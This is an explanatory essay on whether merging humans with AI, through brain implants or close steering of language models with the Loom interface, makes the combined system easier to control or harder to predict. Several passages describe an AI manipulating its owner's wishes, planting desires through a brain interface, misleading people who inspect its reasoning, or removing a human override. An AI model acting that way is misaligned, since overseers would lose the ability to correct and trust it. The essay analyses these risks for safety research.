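# Would merging humans with AI make the combined system easier to control or harder to predict?

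## What merging, control and predictability mean

Scientists and engineers have proposed joining people closely to computers since at least 1960, and some writers now recommend it to keep AI under human direction. Others expect the human half to make things worse. An essay from the World Economic Forum (2017) calls humans "fiendishly complex and unpredictable", says greed and fear drove their evolution, and invites readers to imagine merging those qualities with AI.

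Part of the disagreement is about words. "Merging" can mean anything from using a text editor to having a brain implant, and a controllable system is not always predictable. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for the argument that brain implants would make AI safer, found no published account of what merging would consist of, and concluded that most proposals amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer. A more neutral word is *hybrid*, meaning a system in which a person and an AI jointly produce decisions or actions, whether through a screen or an implant.

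### Two papers from 1960

The word "cyborg" comes from *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960), which proposed devices that would regulate an astronaut's body without his attention. Clynes and Kline wrote that a space traveller who must constantly check and adjust equipment just to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". In one of their examples, a sensor reads the astronaut's blood pressure, a controller compares it with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the difference sets the dose of a drug. Implantable pumps already existed, and the article included a photograph of a rat with one under its skin. The astronaut makes no decisions in this loop, which was designed to leave him free to explore and think.

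Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people and computers to think in partnership. When he recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. A computer could do that work, while people would, "at least in the early years", set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He expected the partnership to be useful until then, for about 15 years, though he said it might be 10 or 500.

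### Degrees of coupling

Hybrids differ in their *coupling*, meaning how much, how fast and in which directions the person and the AI influence each other. Licklider showed why speed matters by imagining a commander who directs a battle using the computing service of Licklider's day. The calculation takes only 47 seconds, but the commander formulates the problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and gets the printout next week, when the battle is already over.

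At the loose end of the range, a person approves or rejects what the machine proposes. Licklider mentioned SAGE, the American air-defence system, whose computers suggested courses of action. Today's equivalent is a person who approves the steps of an *agent*, an AI system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Engineers say that such a design has a *human in the loop* if a person must choose, approve or correct an action before the system takes it. Plenty of automation is looser. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) describes how an airliner's autopilot moves pilots from direct control to supervision, so that they take over when something happens that the autopilot wasn't designed to handle.

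Coupling is closer when a person steers a model's text as the model produces it. Loom, a writing interface for language models, displays possible continuations as a tree. The user can jump to any point, ask for new continuations from there, and cut branches that no longer follow the line of thought. Loom's users mostly want a *base model*, which is a language model trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. Loom is the standard example in *Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus that people should work with models this closely while remaining "the only one steering". Steering here means choosing the direction of the thinking, for which the model supplies a great deal of material.

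A brain-computer interface may read signals from the brain without sending any back. Johnson's *The Reality of Cyborgs and a Look into the Future* describes the Stentrode, a device from the company Synchron that picks up brain signals and transmits them wirelessly. Surgeons can implant it without open surgery. Phil O'Keefe, a trial participant who cannot use his hands because of paralysis, used it to post messages on Twitter. The implant only sends signals out of his brain, so he sees and hears the computer's response as he would if he were using a keyboard.

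An interface that also writes sends signals from the machine back to the person. The nearest working case in Johnson's survey is a bionic leg from Hugh Herr's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A computer in the leg receives signals from the wearer's nervous system and sends signals back, so that the wearer can feel the limb's position, speed and torque. An interface that delivers an AI's advice is still hypothetical. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* imagines an airport guard with an augmentation that scans thousands of faces a day and alerts him to possible threats. The MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* treats experiments on such direct integration as infeasible for now, because the interfaces are immature and the ethical constraints are severe,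 and simulates the arrangement inside a language model instead. Claims about writing an AI's output into a brain are therefore, for now, extrapolations from looser hybrids.

The degree of coupling also doesn't determine what the person contributes. niplav describes three possible roles. The person might rate outcomes that the AI then tries to bring about, do one part of the AI's thinking, such as long-term planning, or simply be able to override the AI's choices. Two people with identical implants could therefore have quite different amounts of influence over what the AI does.

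### Controllability

*Controllability* is how reliably a named party can direct, correct or stop a system. In engineering, control means adjusting an input so that an output behaves as desired. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find this too narrow because governments and schoolteachers can be in control without any such input to adjust. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a lottery winner did not control the win, because buying a ticket does not reliably produce one, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

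Chin and colleagues set four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and later change them. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, and the goals of its parts must fit together well enough. They also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach the goal, and they allow the two to overlap. In a hybrid they overlap a good deal, since the person sets the goal and is also part of the system that pursues it. An AI that shapes what the person sees or wants could therefore weaken control by influencing which goals the person sets, even if all the controls still work.

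Obedience comes in kinds as well. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop on a highway:

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, in the middle of the road.
- Under implicit control it applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder.
- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and pulls in at the first rest stop.
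- Under delegated control it waits for no command at all and stops at the gym, because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want. The example shows that an aligned system may not be controllable, since the car at the gym may have judged its passenger's long-term interests perfectly while giving the passenger no say. People who distrust the human half of a hybrid worry about the reverse case, where the hybrid obeys its human member perfectly and so carries out that person's bad decisions too. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control as one system's ability to influence another towards the states it desires, and notes that such control is not enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices.

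People can lose control of an AI system even if it doesn't rebel. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates active loss, in which an AI system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing the same. It also allows for an AI that is out of control merely because it is unpredictable, with no goal of its own.

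### Predictability

*Predictability* is how accurately an observer can forecast what a system will do. The forecast can cover every word and movement, or only whether things turn out well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for forecasting the second, using "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. A forecast of full behaviour would be a strange requirement for a system whose whole use is to produce something new.

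The formal definition of predictability includes people in the system being forecast. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for how well one can predict a language model's scores, describes an "AI ecosystem" at time *t* as a tuple, E = ⟨I, S, U, R⟩. I is the set of problems, S the set of AI systems, U the set of users or operators, and R the record of which user gave which problem to which system and what output came back. A further variable, V, records whether an output was valid, for instance whether the answer was correct. The forecaster uses the history of earlier ecosystems, outputs and validities. If the user changes, the forecast may have to change as well, even if the model stays the same. One could therefore measure whether the human part of a hybrid adds uncertainty by comparing forecasting errors with and without that person in U.

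Chess shows how far apart the two kinds of forecast can lie. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes the case of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could name all its moves in advance could play as well as it did, so its programmers necessarily gave up that ability when they built a player better than themselves. They could still say with confidence that it would try to win, and probably would. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities that an observer would have assigned to Deep Blue's move in the same position. Move by move, the observer's forecasts for the two players are identical, yet the observer expects to lose to one and beat the other. Surprises also mean opposite things. An unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, and an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.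 What makes Deep Blue's result predictable is that it has a known goal and is good at reaching it. (In a very simple game, where everyone already knows the best play, the moves are predictable too.)

Kees and janus make a related claim about language models. An agent's preferences push its behaviour towards certain outcomes, which makes it easier to predict but harder to steer towards other outcomes. A base model has no such preferences, and a small change in the prompt can completely change its text. It can therefore be steered in almost any direction, but its output becomes harder to predict the longer it runs unattended. If this is right, the model that is easier to steer is also harder to predict. However, predicting an agent from its preferences requires knowing what they are, and *Cyborgism* points out that an AI's preferences are nearly always hidden inside its neural network. Deep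 Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it themselves. An observer who is wrong about an AI's goal will make confident but incorrect predictions.

Controllability and predictability therefore vary separately, and all four combinations occur:

| | Predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | A pocket calculator, for the person using it | A car with an impulsive driver, for an instructor who has a second brake pedal |
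| **Not controllable** | The sunrise, for everyone | A market "flash crash" set off by a trading algorithm, for an ordinary investor |

The car is the relevant example for hybrids. The instructor cannot predict when the driver will swerve or speed up, but can stop the car every time. Being able to stop it is enough for some purposes, but not if the car moves faster than the instructor can react.

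### By whom, to whom, and compared with what

Each entry in the table names a party because the answer depends on the party. Kasparov could predict a hard game but could not control how Deep Blue played, while an IBM engineer could have switched the machine off. Chin and colleagues add that control also depends on the level being considered. Deep Blue's programmers did not control individual moves but had complete authority over the program's purpose, so losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

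The parties in a hybrid may have opposed interests. Clynes and Kline, for example, considered an astronaut who becomes psychotic on a long voyage. Such a patient often denies that anything is wrong and may refuse medication, so they recommended that someone on earth or another crew member be able to trigger the drug remotely. This would give the ground station more control over the astronaut and leave him with less control over himself, so saying that "humans stay in control" would be true but wouldn't specify which humans.

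Predictability depends on the observer in the same way. Loom is partly meant to help its users build an intuition for how a model's text will develop, so practised users may have a fair idea of what they and the model will produce together. Regulators and employers will often see only the finished text, so they will have much less information to predict from.

A comparison also needs a baseline. The Conversation observes that people trust a calculator because it does precisely what they want, and that the errors nearly always come from a person pressing the wrong key. A person with a calculator is more reliable than the same person doing sums by hand, but less reliable than a calculator that receives its numbers directly from another machine, because the person is now the main source of error. Someone who hopes that a human partner will restrain an erratic AI and someone who fears that AI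 will amplify human impulsiveness could both be right about the same hybrid, because the first is comparing it with the AI alone and the second is usually comparing it with the person alone.

Implants need a different comparison, with a looser hybrid of the same person and the same AI. niplav thinks someone typing at a keyboard can probably do everything to a computer that a person with an implant could, only more slowly. If so, advocates of implants have to show what the extra speed and closeness add to control.

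## The view that an AI joined to the brain would share its owner's goals

Elon Musk thinks that a fast enough connection would turn AI from a separate machine into part of its owner's mind. He explained the idea to Sam Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview from the early months of OpenAI, the AI company that both men helped to found. The blogger Tim Urban gave a much longer account in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), drawing on conversations with Musk about his brain-implant company, Neuralink. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

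1. AI will become far more intelligent than people, and nobody is going to stop its development.
2. A separate AI may have goals that conflict with people's, or a small group may use it to dominate everyone else.
3. Phones and computers are already a digital extension of the person, and only the slow connection keeps them apart from the mind. A fast brain-computer interface (BCI) would make AI a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (instincts and emotions) and the cortex (thinking).
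4. That layer would feel like part of oneself.
5. An AI that is part of oneself pursues what one wants.
6. If everyone who wants such a layer can have it, billions of people will share the power of AI and can restrain one another.
7. So no separate AI is left to fear, and the future depends on what people collectively want.

Musk told Altman that widespread merging would "solve the control problem as well", though he presented it as the best option he could think of, not something he was advocating. When Urban objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than a person with an implant, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve everything but called it "directionally correct". He also didn't want anyone to develop superintelligence much before people could merge with it.

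In this account, bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries per second, makes the AI a third layer. A person typing on a phone moves only two thumbs, and Musk thinks an AI would act by itself rather than wait for such slow instructions. In his view, the faster the connection, the less separate the AI is from the person.

Musk bases his claim about how this would feel on the way people talk. They say "I'm hungry" even though the limbic system produces the hunger. In the same way, he expects them to say "I got it" when their AI solves a problem, and to experience a disagreement with it as an argument with themselves. The idea made sense to Urban one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he confused them both.

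Nobody has experienced this kind of merger with an AI, but people with brain implants have used them to control a cursor. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of Neuralink's own publications, describes how a new user moves the cursor by trying to move a hand, and within minutes stops thinking about the hand. This is some evidence that a device can quickly come to feel natural. But a cursor has no goals of its own, so this isn't evidence about whose goals an AI would pursue.

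The claim about billions of users addresses a different worry. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says he wants to prevent governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence in a purely digital form. But giving everyone an AI layer wouldn't stop someone from building an AI with no person attached. Urban also describes the implant as connecting its owner to a customised AI in the cloud. Whoever runs the cloud service could influence many minds at once, which is close to the monopoly Musk wants to avoid.

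### Altman's and Kurzweil's versions

Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), argues from conflict. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so people and AI had better become one team whose members care about each other. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he describes is that people act as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

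Merging doesn't require electrodes in Altman's version. A close friendship with a chatbot would count, and he thinks the process had already begun with phones, social media feeds and search engines. But his examples mostly show machines influencing people. He writes that phones tell people what to do, that no single person understands the algorithms any longer, and that he was badly addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. By his own account, people can lose control as they merge with AI. The single team he describes would be safe because its members cared about one another's well-being, but an AI that cares about people's well-being is already aligned, and he doesn't explain how merging would make an AI care.

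The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calls computers "an extension of us" in a statement quoted in EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024), and sees no rivalry between them and humans. Publishers Weekly's review *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes how he expects this to work. Around 2045, brain-computer interfaces would add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for most higher thinking.

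This might avoid a difficulty in Musk's version. Blank virtual neurons that learned only from their owner's brain would start with no goals that could conflict with the owner's, whereas a ready-made AI already has whatever goals its training gave it. But Kurzweil expects people to engineer these interfaces "aided by superhuman AI", so they would already need some other way to keep that AI safe. Musk's version depends on people having the interfaces before superhuman AI exists.

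### From "it feels like me" to "it does what I want"

Musk gives hardly any argument for the fifth premise, that an AI which is part of a person pursues what that person wants. He says that an AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them, but something can feel like part of a person and still work against that person, as a wish planted by a hacker would. Urban worries in his own essay that a hacker could use a brain interface to change someone's vote, or to make someone want to do something terrible, without the victim ever knowing.

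An AI with the same access and different goals could do what the hacker does. niplav adds that people have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, while the brain probably has no comparable defence against interference with its neurons. People can distrust advice they recognise as coming from outside, and an AI that felt like oneself would remove that safeguard.

Musk supports this view mainly by comparison with the brain's existing layers. He told Altman that the cortex and the limbic system generally work well together, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he adds that the cortex spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. He expects AI to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The comparison is appealing because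 it offers a working example of a more intelligent system that serves a less intelligent one.

niplav calls the comparison "leaky", on the grounds that the limbic system isn't well described as a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. In Musk's comparison the AI takes the place of the cortex, so the objection needs some adjustment. The cortex is indeed the more intelligent of the two, but it didn't arrive from elsewhere with goals of its own. Both parts develop in one body and depend on the same body to survive. A company trains an AI separately, for the company's purposes, and can run it without any particular person.

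In Urban's example, the limbic system drives someone to eat a ninth sweet because it evolved when sugar was scarce, while the prefrontal cortex opposes the urge. His essay suggests that an interface might help by separating the pleasure of eating cake from the nutrition, or by turning down sugar cravings on a schedule. In both cases the more intelligent layer prevails by changing what the simpler layer experiences or wants. An AI could likewise keep its owner satisfied by adjusting the owner's wishes. The two would then share the same goals, but the AI would have chosen them, so by Chin and colleagues' standard the owner would have lost control.

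Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, approaches the problem through consent. Let Φ_H be the processing capacity of the natural brain and ΔΦ′ the capacity that a machine adds. The total, Φ_H + ΔΦ′, can grow without limit. Kitamura then makes two assumptions:

- Only processing in the user's own brain can determine whether consent is valid.
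- The information that flows between brain and machine, I_flow, cannot exceed what the brain can process, so I_flow ≤ Φ_H.

If g is the capacity for authentic consent, and g rises with both the brain's capacity and the flow, then

g(Φ_H, I_flow) ≤ g(Φ_H, Φ_H).

The right-hand side doesn't contain ΔΦ′, so a bigger machine never raises the upper limit. Kitamura proposes getting around this by adding lab-grown brain tissue. That would raise Φ_H itself, but he assumes the tissue would put the user's identity at greater risk as it grew.

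The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Kitamura does not test it on data. A defender of Musk could reply that people validly approve much work by approving its general direction, as when they hire a lawyer. That seems right, but clients can rely on such approval only if the lawyer is trustworthy, and the merger was supposed to make the AI trustworthy.

### What an interface could add to control

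An interface might still help with alignment in less ambitious ways. niplav reports that Robert Long separates three uses: enhancing human thinking, merging people with AI, and aiding alignment by giving an AI better data about what people value. Only merging depends on the AI becoming part of the self. The table splits merging into niplav's three roles for the person, labelled by what the person supplies: values, cognition or policies (the rules by which an AI chooses its actions).

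| Use of the interface | Control it would add | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Supervisors could follow and check more of what an AI does | Supervisors gain more from it than people who are making AI more capable |
| Alignment aid | The AI would have fuller information about what people approve of | Researchers can interpret the brain signals, and the AI acts on what it learns |
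| Merging: person supplies values | The AI would seek the outcomes that the person rates highest | The ratings express what the person really wants, and the AI doesn't manipulate them |
| Merging: person supplies cognition | A person would do the dangerous part of the thinking, such as long-term planning | Engineers can isolate that part, and a person can do it well enough |
| Merging: person supplies policies | The person could overrule the AI's choices | The AI doesn't try to remove the override |

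Enhancement might mean holding about 11 items in mind instead of 7, or sending a colleague a whole mental model instead of explaining it. niplav doubts that these abilities would favour safety, because people working to make AI more capable could use the same devices. The benefit might also be short-lived. If an implant makes supervisors twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable would cancel the gain.

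Aiding alignment looks like the safest of these uses because it only requires reading from the brain. An AI that cannot write to the brain cannot plant wishes there, but it could still learn more about human psychology. If a person used an interface to inspect the AI's reasoning as it happened, an AI that understood the inspection tools could also arrange its internal workings to make the display misleading.

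niplav thinks the brain probably doesn't keep its final goals clearly separate from the means of reaching them, so an engineer couldn't simply connect an AI to someone's values. An override gives the person real power, but it also gives a maximiser, an AI that pursues its own goal as fully as possible, a reason to get rid of the override or the person. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a maximiser. The second possibility is worth taking seriously. niplav assumes maximisers mainly because he lacks a satisfactory mathematical description of anything else, and an AI with weaker or more limited goals might tolerate a human partner. Its restraint would then come from how its developers built it rather than from the implant, which would add speed.

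niplav's own estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment rose by a factor of about 1.5 while collecting these arguments, though niplav admits to not having thought much about the number.

### Implants in late 2026

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants by 28 January 2026, according to Tesla Mag. The company gave the number as more than 30 in November, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a trial in patients with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses people. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) describes the trial as pivotal, which means it is a late-stage study meant to provide the main evidence for approval. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) points out that the FDA has permitted the trial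 but hasn't approved the implant, which remains investigational.

Neuralink's main product records activity in the brain areas that control the hands and arms, and converts it into commands for a computer, phone or robotic arm. This can make an enormous difference to a paralysed person, but it is far from merging a person with AI, because the implant transmits attempted movements and doesn't involve an AI in the user's thinking. In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027. At the end of October 2026, no health authority had approved a Neuralink device even for patients.

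Work on closer connections is at an earlier stage. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received a US patent for an interface made from neurons grown outside the body. The neurons would sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that a camera or electrodes would record their activity and light would stimulate them. The patent doesn't show that such a device works in people. Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to deliver magnetically controlled nanoparticles to the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Subsense is still doing preclinical work, including experiments on mice, and that the headset it displayed was a nonfunctional mock-up.

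Altman has written about a merge and has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue it. pinishv, a personal technology site, described early plans for the company to raise $250 million at a valuation of $850 million, with much of the money coming from OpenAI. *The Merge is a Business Plan*, a critical blog post by dataojitori (2026), dates OpenAI's lead investment to 15 January 2026. Both are weak sources for the financial details. The funding shows that investors expect something from brain interfaces, but not that merging would keep AI under control.

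### How fast the connection is

Musk's argument depends on speed, which can be measured in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means making one such choice every second. According to Neuralink figures reported by Tesla Mag, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one, named Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week.

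The company reported these numbers itself, and they include its best performers. Even if we take them at face value, an implant can give someone who cannot use a computer mouse roughly the speed of one, but it would add little for an able-bodied person.

Speech is faster, so someone who wants to give an AI more instructions per minute can talk to it. Participants who assigned letters to ten imagined fingers typed up to 40 words per minute, while ordinary conversation runs at about 150. If a word takes six characters, including the space, and English carries about one bit per character (Shannon's estimate), 40 words per minute is about 4 bits per second and conversation about 15.

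The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour in general runs at only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. If they are right, an implant that bypassed the hands would still be limited by how fast the person can decide what to do, and Musk's hope of raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would fail for deliberate commands.

The estimate doesn't rule out other channels. An implant could send information into the brain, or record reactions that a person never shows, such as brief disapproval. Such recordings might be useful for training an AI, but they wouldn't let the person make more decisions per second.

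### Mutual regulation in place of outside control

In their position paper *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) agree with Musk that AI is becoming part of the person, but they think this is already happening without implants and creates its own risks. They argue that developers cannot make AI safe by constraining it from outside, and that safety has to come from "cognitive co-regulation", in which a person and an AI continually shape and limit each other's thinking. The person sets goals and judges values, while the AI finds patterns and calculates.

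Their reason is that AI now affects people before conscious thought begins. A news feed or recommendation system selects what someone sees, and the person then reasons about the selection. Gutoreva and colleagues call this preparatory stage "System 0", a term from earlier work. If it works as they describe, an AI may influence an overseer's attention and assumptions before the overseer judges it, and the overseer may end up in "cognitive surrender", handing over their judgement without reflection.

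The evidence that Gutoreva and colleagues cite does not fully support their claim. They point to neurofeedback, in which people see measurements of their own brain activity and learn to change it, and to health apps that time their support to the user's condition. They also cite Spotify Wrapped, a yearly summary of a user's listening, which they say users accept as self-knowledge. These examples show that software can take part in a feedback loop with a person, and sometimes help, but none shows a person successfully regulating an AI that has different goals. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, that System 0 still needs empirical testing, and that claims based on chatbots may not apply to agents that work over long periods.

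They suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This measure is symmetric, so a person who copies everything the AI suggests and an AI that follows every instruction could get the same score. They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would at least detect copying. But a person may also differ from the AI out of stubbornness or error, so researchers would need to know who was right.

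Gutoreva and colleagues make a better case that outside control is insufficient than that co-regulation can replace it. If an AI can influence its user's judgement unnoticed, that is a reason to have someone outside the pair check it as well. They promise design principles in their abstract but only scatter recommendations through the paper. They say AI systems should reveal their sources where possible, communicate uncertainty, let users compare sources, and prompt them to verify claims when the stakes are high. Developers would have to impose all of these measures on the AI from outside.

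## Cyborgism: the view that the human should do all the steering

Musk's proposal works only if the AI that joins a person's mind already has suitable goals. Cyborgism is meant to avoid that requirement by using an AI with no goals. Kees and janus proposed cyborgism in 2023 as a way to speed up alignment research, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, coined the name.

Kees and janus wanted an alternative to a plan OpenAI had recently published, in which automated assistants would do more and more of the alignment research and people would mostly supervise them. They expected a powerful agent to eventually take control of the future from humans unless people coordinated to prevent it, so they didn't want to help anyone build better agents. They aimed only to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI in the time that remained.

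### Why a model without goals

The proposal depends on how a base model writes. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the procedure. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs from the same opening usually produce different texts.

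Kees and janus argue that a base model treats the text so far as something that has already happened and only predicts how it goes on, never making a less accurate prediction to push the text in some direction. An agent's preferences, by contrast, affect its thinking at critical points, and many small nudges add up to an outcome. Someone who thinks with the help of a base model therefore brings only their own preferences to the process, while someone who uses an agent also lets in the agent's, usually without being able to see what they are.

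Left alone, a base model is a poor worker. It drifts off the subject, and one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, because the model takes its own earlier text as evidence of what kind of document it is continuing. It doesn't know today's date unless the date is in the prompt. Developers usually see these as faults to train away. Kees and janus think that removing them is how one builds an agent, so they would keep the faults and have a person compensate for them. They also see an advantage in each one:

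| Property of a base model | Problem if it works alone | Advantage if a person steers |
|---|---|---|
| It favours no outcome | It wanders off the task | It will follow any line of thought |
| It works only from the text in its prompt | It loses the thread of a long document | It can approach a problem afresh when someone changes the prompt |
| It has no fixed identity or situation | It loses touch with the facts | It can reason from many viewpoints and from false assumptions |
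| Its output varies widely | Its worst answers are very bad | Its best answers can be original, and a person can pick them out |

In cyborgism, the human keeps control of agency, planning and setting goals. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023) calls these the "dangerous bits" of AI. In niplav's terms, the human does one part of the thinking, and the safety of the arrangement depends on whether that part is the one that matters.

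Kees and janus also reject a compromise that many people find natural, an AI that only answers questions. To answer well, such an AI has to try to be right, break a question into parts and keep track of a long argument. An agent needs the same skills, so they regard research on question-answering AI as about as risky as research on agents.

### How a person uses Loom

Suppose a researcher uses Loom to look for objections to a safety proposal. A base model continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions, so she writes the opening of an imaginary online discussion, pastes in a summary of the proposal and begins a reply with "The main problem with this is". She asks for five continuations. One changes the subject, two repeat the summary, one is gibberish and one raises an objection she hadn't thought of. She keeps that one, prunes the others and asks for five more from where it ends.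 If the discussion later becomes dull, she can go back to any earlier point and start a new branch.

janus works in much this way, usually with fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes with more than a hundred, and rarely lets the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. janus types very little, perhaps half a sentence or a single word. The largest tree that janus has grown like this comes to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single path to about 300.

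The method grew out of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a "retry" button. In 2020 the game was janus's only access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The first attempt was typically far worse than what the model could produce after enough retries, but each retry took 15 seconds and the game couldn't keep alternatives. janus wrote a program that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The stories improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced that the game's operators had upgraded the model. They hadn't, and if janus's account is right, the improvement came from choosing among the continuations. However, janus was an enthusiast judging text that janus had selected, and nobody made a blind comparison.

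Reynolds and McDonell tested an early branching interface for GPT-3 on five users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. Three of them reported a creative freedom they had never imagined. But when the interface made generating text easy and editing difficult, users became passive and relied almost entirely on the model's output. Design flaws could also destroy a user's feeling of having written the work.

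Reynolds and McDonell regard choosing without writing as the passive way to use such a tool, but janus, who works this way, says it gives surprisingly precise control. Both could be right, since a user who knows what to look for can steer by choosing, while one who just takes the most entertaining branch is mostly following the model.

### Why the person would make the hybrid more predictable

A base model becomes harder to predict the longer it runs unattended, and Kees and janus compare it to a ball rolling over uneven ground. Preferences keep an agent on course, and in a cyborg those preferences come from the person. They note in a footnote that the person and the model together function as an agent.

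On the cyborgist view, the human makes the combined system easier to predict, which is the opposite of what the World Economic Forum's essay suggests. The two claims have different baselines. A person with a purpose is more predictable than a base model running on its own, but may be less predictable than a well-tested machine built for one task.

The argument also assumes that the person has a stable purpose. Someone who uses Loom to draft a reply to a complaint probably does, but janus uses it for open-ended exploration, often deliberately uses the model's tendency to invent things, and almost always expects the purpose of a text to change along the way. An observer who knew what janus wanted at the start could therefore predict little about the finished text. Kees and janus happily accept this unpredictability because they are looking for rare good ideas and can throw the rest away.

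janus makes a further claim about prediction, that people who work this closely with models become the best human overseers, since they know what to expect and notice when something odd happens. As evidence, janus mentions having written in 2020 about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before this was widely recognised. That is a real success, but janus chose the example. A proper test would compare how well Loom users and other people forecast a model's output on text that neither group has seen.

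### How much the person contributes

Information theory gives a rough measure of the person's share. Choosing one of five equally likely branches supplies log₂(5) bits, or about 2.3. If the user does this 20 times, the total is

20 × log₂(5) ≈ 46 bits.

Shannon estimated that text carries about one bit per character, so a finished text of 4,000 characters (about 670 words) carries about 4,000 bits. The person supplied 46 of them, about 1 per cent, and the rest came from the model and its random draws.

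Even 46 bits is a maximum, because predictable choices carry less information. Suppose an observer can guess the user's choice 80 per cent of the time and has no idea which of the other four branches she will take when the guess is wrong. Each choice then carries about 1.1 bits, and 20 choices carry about 22.

*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applies the same reasoning to a picture made with the image generator Midjourney. By its estimate, a careful user contributed at most 20 bits through the written prompt, 20 through five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images, 13 through earlier ratings of other images, 9 through a style reference and about 3 through retouching and enlarging, for a total of fewer than 65 bits. A careless blogger who types a couple of words and takes the first result contributes fewer than 10. The careful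 user's picture contains about six times as much of its maker's intention, but it took perhaps 100 times the work.

So "only the human steers" cannot mean that the human supplies most of the content. Kees and janus don't claim this, and they can reply that bits measure how much someone chose, not how much the choice mattered. Twenty choices among five branches pick out one path from about 95 trillion. Most of the 4,000 bits settle details that nobody cares about, such as whether a sentence begins with "but" or "however". Gwern makes a similar point about pictures, where meaningless squiggles take many bits to record exactly. Someone who decides whether a report recommends approval or rejection supplies only one bit, but readers may act on that bit alone.

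This reply seems right, but only if the branches differ in ways the person cares about. If a certain conclusion turns up in one continuation out of 1,000, a user who reads five at a time will need about 200 rounds to see it once. Typing is far more efficient. A six-character word, including the space, carries about 6 bits, as much as a choice among 64 branches. The occasional words that janus inserts may therefore steer the text more than one would expect from their length.

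A slant that runs through all the branches is harder to deal with, because the user may never notice it. A commenter on *Cyborgism* gave the example of a model that, without being asked to play a part, writes that men are doctors and women are nurses. The commenter argued that such a model has mistaken beliefs about the world, and that a researcher should worry about thinking with it. A base model may favour no outcome and still have strong tendencies, learned from its training text, that greatly affect where the user ends up.

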